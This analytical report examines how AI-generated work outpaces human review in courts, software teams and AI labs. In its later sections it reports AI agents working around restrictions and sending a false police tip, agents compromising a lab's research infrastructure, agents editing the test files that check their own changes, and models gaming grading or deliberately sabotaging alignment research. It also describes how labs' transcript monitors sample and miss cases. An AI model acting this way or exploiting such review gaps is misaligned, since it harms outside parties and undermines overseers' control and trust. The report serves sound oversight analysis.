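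*IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports that 94% of Brazil's judiciary was using AI by July 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the American one because it is a year newer and covers AI in general, including systems that only sort documents. American use has probably grown since the survey, but even if every court that planned to adopt generative AI had done so, about two thirds of respondents would still have worked in courts without it.

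Court rules were the most direct obstacle. More than two thirds of respondents said their court did not allow AI for court business, and the share was over 80% in county and municipal courts. An overworked clerk in a court with such a rule could not officially start using a chatbot the way Brazilian judges did.

Professional norms help to explain those bans. More than a third of respondents named over-reliance as the consequence they feared most, and one law clerk predicted that AI would become "a shoddy substitute for thinking". A quarter worried most about malicious uses such as forged court orders or fabricated evidence. Judges value weighing each case personally, and their authority depends on it, so delegation threatens a part of the work that matters to them. Managers who buy software to process invoices rarely face that objection.

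Shortages can also keep courts from adopting AI. An understaffed court lacks the people to choose a system, test it, connect it to the case files and train the staff. Nearly a third of respondents expected their technology budget to fall within a year, and few courts offered any training in AI. In the queueing model, an overloaded office has the most to gain from AI and the least time to prepare for it. Many Brazilian judges avoided nearly all of this preparation by using commercial chatbots, but this meant that nobody had tested them on the court's own cases.

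Judicial independence can slow the adoption of AI or speed it up. American judges can refuse a tool that administrators want, and a senior law clerk in the survey expected many of them to need convincing. In Brazil, it let individual judges adopt AI before their courts had chosen a system, and the council then gave national permission. The United States has no single body that could give such permission to every state court, so adoption there takes many separate decisions, and a cautious court delays only its own cases.

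The survey does not show that the courts without AI made better decisions. Some may have coped with the shortage by checking less, as Huang found in the federal appeals courts, and people in their queues still had to wait. Warren calls the slow adoption a missed opportunity, but Thomson Reuters sells AI products to the legal profession and has an interest in that conclusion. The courts' own users expected to save about 2.8 hours a week at first, over the coming year, or 7% of a 40-hour week. By the formula above, that saving would disappear if filings rose by about 7.5%.

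A ban may not keep AI out of courts for long. More than 80% of respondents said their courts used case management, document management and electronic filing systems. Suppliers are adding tools to these systems to summarise files, answer questions about them and build timelines. A court could therefore begin delegating to AI through a routine software update, without anyone deciding that the tool was accurate enough.

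## Software teams: AI writes the code, and AI is asked to check it

AI's contribution to the backlog is much clearer in software than in Brazil's courts, where nobody knows how many of the new lawsuits AI helped to write. In software, AI agents write the code that people then lack the time to check.

Programmers who share a program rarely edit the main version directly. Someone who wants to change it opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the altered lines with a title and a description. A reviewer, usually a colleague, looks for faulty logic, security holes, missing tests and code that others will struggle to understand, then asks for changes or approves. Merging the pull request adds the change to the main version, and the change usually reaches users in a later release. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that review also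 spreads knowledge of the program through the team. A team that stops reading its code therefore loses a way to share that knowledge as well as a chance to find errors.

### How AI fills the review queue

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project in which a developer with an AI agent produced as many pull requests in three days as they had written by hand over the previous three years. It also cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent. The projects added nearly four times as much code as before in the first month, but the increase had disappeared two months later.

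The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
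|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| All pull requests (start = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People who review (start = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with a review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with a review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that received a person's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers dealt with the extra pull requests by approving them without comment or leaving them to AI.

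The company found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. A team that reads less of its code may also find fewer mistakes to undo.

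Unlike a court, which cannot choose how many cases people file, a software team can decide how much code its agents write. This company's target encouraged teams to produce more, because it counted merged pull requests and so rewarded both fast writing and fast approval. He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised a developer's output to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. They treat the company's gains as an upper bound because it gave developers unlimited AI budgets. The often-quoted finding that AI made experienced developers 19% slower comes from a trial of early-2025 tools and is a poor guide to current ones.

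### What the 61% figure counts

Company blogs often repeat that 61% of agent-written pull requests get no review, a figure from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). Votazz, a firm that sells add-ons for development software, presents it in *AI Writes Half Your Code Now* as a sign that human review is "quietly disappearing".

Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the subset they analysed, 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects. Almost two thirds of these came from OpenAI's Codex. They counted a pull request as unreviewed if neither a person nor an AI had left a review comment. Unreviewed pull requests therefore include changes that somebody read and approved without commenting, and changes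 that the project never merged.

Agarwal and colleagues studied a different collection and counted only merged pull requests. The results depend heavily on what researchers count:

| What the study counts | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review by a person or AI, all projects (Duma) | 61% | no figure |
| The same, in projects with both kinds of author (Duma) | 29% | 35% |
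| No recorded review by a person, same projects (Duma) | 70% | 69% |
| Merged without human review, mid-2025 (Agarwal) | over 50% | about 14% |
| Merged without human review, early 2026 (Agarwal) | approaching 14% | about 14% |

Within the same projects, agents' work was slightly less likely than people's to go without any review. The 61% therefore probably reflects the kind of project that relies on agents more than a habit of accepting their work without review. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes.

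Agarwal and colleagues' figures suggest that projects first merged agents' work unread and later began to treat it like anyone else's. The opposite happened at the company He and colleagues describe, where the volume of code kept rising towards a target. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who told the agent what to write. Agarwal and colleagues caution that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

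### Waiting times, acceptance and later defects

A pull request can wait a long time for a reviewer. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied AI agents' changes from June and July 2025 that altered both a program and the files that control how a team tests and releases it. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these changes were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Reviewed changes took a median of 16 to 50 hours.

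AI-written pull requests at He and colleagues' company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable work by the same author. Two vendors report larger delays, but both sell tools for measuring software teams and benefit if managers believe they have a bottleneck. LinearB found that agents' pull requests waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer to start as those written without AI, according to Engineering Leadership's *Code Review is the New Bottleneck For Engineering Teams*. Faros AI reported that teams with high AI use spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request.

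Projects accept most of what agents submit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 6,774 merged out of 11,048 that projects had closed, or 61%. (The unreviewed share is also 61%, by coincidence.) Comparing overall merge rates for agents and people can mislead here too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which studies code that sets up servers, found that projects merged 87% of agent-written changes that did not disclose the agent, a higher rate than for people's changes. But within the same project, those changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, and changes that disclosed an agent were 10 points less likely.

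Merged agent code also needed more repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked which later changes fixed a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. In projects where both agents and people wrote code, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Agents wrote about 70% of the fixes to their own changes, so much of this rework may have taken people little time, though someone still had to notice the fault. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older agents.

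### Do reviewers get used to agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

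The longer waits and fewer comments are consistent with a review threshold that rises as the queue grows. This is some of the closest field evidence for the claim that a backlog makes people pass more AI work unexamined. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and fewer faults to comment on. The longer waits might also reflect a change in when agents submitted their work.

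### What AI reviewers flag and how often developers act on it

Many teams now have an AI reviewer read code changes first. The simplest kind receives only the changed lines and a description of the change. A more capable one can open the rest of the program, read the request that led to the change, and run tests. Neither has information about what the team wanted unless somebody wrote it down.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers also asked what the code's author had intended, discussed tests and explained the project's conventions.

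Developers adopted 16.6% of the edits that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the AI reviewers made far more suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. Developers had to consider about six AI suggestions for every one they adopted, compared with about two from people, and reading them places a new demand on scarce attention.

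Some unused suggestions still had value. In a sample of 383 that developers had answered but not adopted, 29% were wrong, but in another 24% the developer had fixed the problem a different way. Better filtering may also help. According to Votazz, Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer that filters out its doubtful comments, reports that 38.7% of the tool's comments led to changes in Atlassian's own projects, compared with 44.45% of comments written by people.

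In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the same research group (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects to see whether AI reviewers improve the process as a whole. Reviews started by an AI agent often led to faster decisions, but not to better review by the study's measures. The study counted warning signs, such as changes of more than 500 lines or an author who relies on the same reviewer, so it does not show how many bugs got through.

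### What AI reviewers miss

Researchers can count the bugs a reviewer misses only if they already know which changes are faulty. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, collected 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that was found later. The best AI reviewers they tested caught about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would overrate it.

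Human reviewers have no comparable score, but the projects had merged all 174 changes, so anyone who reviewed them had missed the bugs too. An AI that catches a third of the bugs people missed is a valuable addition. The results don't justify removing the people, because the test leaves out the bugs they did catch. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are also several generations old.

Shen and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check. The models accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort, but the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 45% of them. The worst, Haiku 5.5 at low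 effort, accepted 78%.

This test is hard because it contains only errors that ordinary tests had missed. It may also be unfair for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, because the stricter test may check something that the original request never asked for. Shen's company makes a tool that sends every change to an AI reviewer, so it had little to gain from an unflattering result.

Shen and colleagues report that about 17% of agents' Django changes that pass the usual tests fail stricter ones. Suppose a team receives 1,000 such changes, 167 of them wrong. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong changes would stop 92 and let 75 through. Across all settings, the models also rejected about 9% of the correct changes, which would be about 71 here. The share of merged changes that are wrong would therefore fall from 17% to 9%. The Opus reviews cost an average of about nine cents each, so this is a cheap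 way to remove about half the errors, but the team still needs another way to find the rest.

AI review can do much better in a narrower setting. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that automated checks and AI review together stopped 64 of 65 defects that researchers had planted in a scientific toolkit. Some models rejected none of the 69 changes without a planted defect and others rejected up to 40, though most of these objections were about a real weakness. Planted defects are probably easier to spot than natural ones.

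### Does the reviewer share the author's blind spots?

In the example above, a second AI reviewer that also misses 45% of wrong changes would leave 34 of the 75 remaining errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but all 75 if it missed exactly the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this overlap is a real danger when models come from the same family, because they share training data and design. It also points out that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself.

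In experiments, only some models tend to miss their own coding errors when they review their work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code and then judge whether the new version behaved the same way. In 262 cases the new version behaved differently, and the model that wrote it approved it in 32% of those cases. Five models caught essentially all of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. How often a model made errors did not predict how well it caught them, so a team has to test its reviewing separately from its coding.

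A model may catch more of its own errors if it checks its work in a fresh conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a test in which 14 older open-source models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when these appeared to come from someone else. Using a different company's model is less certain to help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites research which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that the more accurate models had more errors in common.

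Few teams seem to separate writing code from checking it. Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of the 928 public conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written the code. That figure covers only reviews of changes that an agent submitted under its own account, so it leaves out much of the code that people write with AI.

### Approval prompts

Coding agents can also pause to ask for the user's permission before they delete a file or run an unfamiliar command. Users approve nearly all of these requests. Most are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, but someone who has already approved a hundred requests that day is unlikely to study the next one.

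Developers of coding agents have therefore moved much of the approval to automated checks. Some let the agent run a fixed list of safe commands, or confine it to a part of the computer where it can do little damage. Others use a second model to screen each action and prompt the user only about the risky ones. If such a check stops dangerous actions that users would have approved, it is safer than the prompts it replaces. Developers can test this by giving both the check and a group of users requests known to be dangerous.

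The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar with finished code. Late in the study, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so many no longer had to wait for a human reviewer.

### Open-source maintainers who restrict intake

Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and they have less control than a company does over what people submit. A well-known example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. AI then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist.

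Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and one careless report in a hundred succeeds. Each report is worth $10 on average to somebody who spends a minute on it, while a volunteer may need an hour to show that it is wrong. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. That removed the financial reason to send careless ones without adding reviewers, but honest researchers also lost their reward.

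Passing the reports to an AI, the obvious way to delegate, would have relied on AI for work it did poorly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at telling which of its findings are real.

The maintainers did not reject AI altogether. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, though the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". Researchers save the maintainers work when they check an AI's findings before reporting them, rather than forwarding them unread and leaving the maintainers to check them. Linux developers moved towards a milder restriction, a required label on AI-assisted changes, which would at least let reviewers know that AI was involved.

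### Why software may be the easier case

A software team has safeguards that a benefits office lacks. It can run thousands of automated tests on every change, however long the review queue is. It can release a new version to 1% of users and watch for failures before releasing it to the rest. It can often restore the previous version within minutes, whereas Australia took years to undo the debts raised under Robodebt. A team that has good tests and can quickly restore the previous version can reasonably merge many small changes that nobody has read.

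These safeguards work less well for some changes. Restoring an old version does not recover stolen passwords. A security hole may cause no visible failure until an attacker finds it, so it can go uncorrected for years without appearing in the figures for reverts and fixes. The old version is also less useful to a team that no longer understands the program well enough to repair it.

An agent can also weaken the safeguards. Some of the changes that Soualhi and Suleiman studied edit the files that run the tests, so a faulty change could alter the check meant to catch it and then pass. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend access rules that stop anyone from changing these files without permission. Only about 4.5% of agents' pull requests changed both the program and these files, so even an overloaded team could probably have a person read each one.

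## Companies that build advanced AI: does the same pattern apply?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models are software teams too, and they use their current models to build the next ones. AI agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, while people decide which results to trust. If those people check less as the volume of work grows, a mistake could end up in a widely used model or in the research meant to keep that model safe.

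### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 could not read the same share of it now, because that would take more than 45 hours a day.

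The figure of 45 needs some caution. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a figure of eight times for the second quarter, based on lines of code, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may count different things.

Progress has sped up much less than code output. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

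OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

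Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At October's success rate, delegating takes an average of 2.6 hours per task, a saving of 13%. At March's rate it takes 3.3 hours, longer than doing the task by hand. Halving the checking time would raise the saving at October's rate to 29%, provided the shorter check still catches every failure. So researchers, like claims examiners with a backlog, have an incentive to check less.

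### Who reviews the work

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI describes people as the final judges, who set research priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. By October, however, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Researchers told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop", so people clearly read and reject some of the output, but the success rates don't show how much of it they read.

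Anthropic has acknowledged that human code review had become "a new bottleneck". At the company, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The company has published more detail about how it monitors its agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two systems. One checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in every 47,000. The other checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. People review the 50 or so that rank highest.

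A person therefore sees about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading all of them would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, and most of the transcripts are probably harmless. But the arrangement depends on the system ranking the serious cases first. If one in 1,000 of the unread transcripts were serious, people would miss about 100 serious cases a week.

AI also does much of the measuring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. For the estimate, Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. OpenAI likewise used an AI classifier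 to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Staff could hardly rate so much work by hand, but if the AI doing the work and the AI rating it both miss an error, it will not appear in the results.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have.

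Anthropic may also have been late in assessing its own speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

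### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in the month, according to The Rundown AI.

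Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, about 0.4%, but it includes only errors that somebody found within a day, before readers had time to work through the collection.

About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. For those papers, a reader needs to check only that the theorem in the code is the one the paper describes. This is far less work than following the whole proof, but the reader still has to understand the subject.

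The other 55% come to about 400 manuscripts. If each takes a specialist 20 hours to check, checking them all would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of one person's full-time work. Generating them took little more than a prompt for each problem. Here AI output is clearly arriving faster than people can check it, but mathematicians do not have to accept a result before checking it, because nobody loses a benefit or goes without treatment if a manuscript waits for a year.

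An AI company has less reason to wait for a check when an agent reports a better training method, because it can use the method immediately. Researchers can test the method by training a model with it, but the computing power for a large test is expensive. The company also usually keeps the result secret, so outside specialists can't find mistakes in it, such as a sign error.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same problem in a survey of more than 600 scientists. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI output. Just as a faster court attracts more lawsuits, a scientist who saves time with AI may spend that time producing more ideas that need testing.

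### A false police tip that took two months to surface

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

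In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The case is direct evidence that an AI company can take a long time to detect and report a harmful action by its own model. It isn't evidence that a backlog caused the delay, because a system that wasn't checking for such actions could have missed this one even without a backlog. The false tip also added to the work of people outside the company, who had no part in deciding how to supervise the model. Volunteers on the curl project similarly had to investigate careless AI-written bug reports.

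### Why the pattern could carry over

The argument that AI companies will delegate decisions to AI too early has four parts. There is some evidence from AI companies for each part, but the evidence for its most worrying step comes from other institutions.

| Part of the argument | Evidence from AI companies | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attention is scarce | Anthropic calls human code review a bottleneck | People examine each piece of work less closely as output grows, as patent examiners did with less time |
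| AI output keeps growing | Code per engineer and agents' running time have risen sharply | Companies become unable to switch the tools off, like an overloaded court that depends on AI drafting |
| Competitors reward speed | Anthropic's filing ties its business to automating AI research | Managers accept weaker evidence to keep up, as the Home Office cut quality checks to clear asylum claims |
| Some errors stay hidden | The false police tip took two months to surface | Hidden errors build up for years, as they did in benefits agencies |

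For companies that build advanced AI, the pressure comes from competitors rather than a queue of people waiting for benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and as a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company has reasons to stress this to investors. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. A company would have less need for rules that bind its competitors if it could comfortably slow down alone.

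A survey of 101 people at OpenAI also provides some evidence of dependence. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the most advanced agents. A team that values its agents this highly will find it hard to stop using them when somebody discovers a fault.

#### Delegating alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If models do more of the work of making AI more capable, people working on alignment without AI may fall behind. OpenAI therefore argues that an automated researcher could also do safety research, but acknowledges that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

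Anthropic tested this in a project it published in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. The team had nine agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Scores ran from 0% (the weak supervisor's own performance) to 100% (the strong model's performance after training on correct answers). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

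The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. More fundamentally, the researchers could score the agents because they already had the correct answers. Nobody will have those answers when AI is more capable than its supervisors, so a method can look successful and still fail where people most need it.

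Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), distinguishes two dangers. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, or the models may deliberately produce bad research. More reviewers would help with the first only if they can recognise good work. The second is worse than anything in the benefits or court cases, because the errors would be deliberate and a model could put them where reviewers look least.

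Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgement in another way. It took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, preferred the first model's suggestion 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the first model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

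If good and bad moments were equally common, always following Claude's advice would give the better next step about 42% of the time. Following it only at the bad moments would work much better, but a researcher who could recognise those moments would already have avoided many of them. The advice is therefore useful as a second opinion, but these results are weak support for letting Claude direct research alone.

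#### Gradual loss of human influence

Delegation could also weaken human control without any single serious error. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. It argues that people lose influence as AI replaces that work, even if every step looks reasonable and no system openly disobeys.

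AI companies offer small examples of the pattern's first steps. One OpenAI team used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but stopped because agents were solving the problems. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic has acknowledged that more capable AI raises questions about how people will maintain their technical expertise. Staff who lose that expertise may still approve every important decision, but they will be less able to identify reasons to reject one.

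This is evidence that some people understand less of their own work. The argument that this leads to whole societies losing control is theoretical, and the records of a few companies aren't enough to settle it.

### What AI companies can do that a benefits office cannot

Some of an AI company's work is easy to check. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one, and Anthropic times how fast it runs. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The checks reject failed attempts, so nobody has to read every one, but a disability office has no such test for whether an applicant can work.

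This advantage covers only part of the work. Companies can measure how fast a program runs, but no test can show that a model will behave well in every situation it will meet. METR's finding of faster progress also concerns well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to check. If companies speed up the easily checked part of their research and leave the rest to the same number of people, a growing share of the unchecked work will be questions without a clear answer.

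AI companies can also add reviewers faster than any public agency. Training a disability examiner takes years, whereas a company can start another thousand AI reviewers as soon as it has the computing power. This may be why METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, even though Anthropic had described human review as a bottleneck in June. Or people may be checking less. The published figures fit both explanations, and the difference matters because AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the models they check.

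#### Slowing their own intake

Like other software teams, an AI company can limit how much work its agents do. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release.

In August the company placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model at the time. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved other models onto the freed machines, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The restriction gave staff more control over the riskiest model without slowing research much. Staff gained little time if the same people had to check the work on the other models.

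Anthropic went further on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

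That waiting period lets staff measure a model's errors before they delegate research to it. Two weeks may be enough to find frequent errors, but probably not one that occurs once in a million actions.

The decision is evidence that a company can delay voluntarily despite competition. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company achieves much less than a coordinated one, because it mainly changes who is in the lead. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later, the company slowed down voluntarily, at least for one training run.

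But the effect on the wider race may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. This is a forecast from a model of future progress, and it doesn't cover whether the delay helps Anthropic check its work. Six weeks could be enough to repair a monitoring system even if the rest of the industry hardly slows down, provided the staff spend the time on the repair and not on reviewing more small experiments.

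### How much time institutions have

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, AI-written research will increasingly look good to an overloaded reviewer whether or not it is good. The three-year figure is his expert judgement, and the evidence on review queues can neither confirm nor rule it out.

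In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend mostly on changes in people and organisations. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view there is time to reform institutions, and making society more resilient is the most neglected defence.

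The slow adoption of AI by American courts and Nevada's unemployment agency supports the view that AI spreads gradually through the wider world. AI companies change their own procedures much faster. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by Claude rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's engineers build the tools, use them and can change the review process themselves, without having to persuade a legislature or wait for a supplier. Slow institutions may therefore give the public time to adapt to AI, but much less protection against a mistake inside the companies that build it.

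## Which safeguards hold under pressure

A backlog does the most damage to safeguards that need reviewers' time for every case, because an overloaded institution will sooner or later carry them out badly. Safeguards that need a fixed amount of time, or time only when something has gone wrong, can keep working while the queue grows.

| Safeguard | Reviewers' work if AI decisions double | Likeliest way to fail |
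|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every case | Doubles | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Instructions to be vigilant | Doubles, if staff follow them | Staff have no time to follow them |
| Explanations for reviewers | Doubles, if staff read them | Nobody reads them |
| Random audits | Stays the same | Managers move the auditors to the backlog |
| Planted test errors | Stays the same | Reviewers learn to recognise them |
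| Automatic logs | Almost none | Nobody studies the logs |
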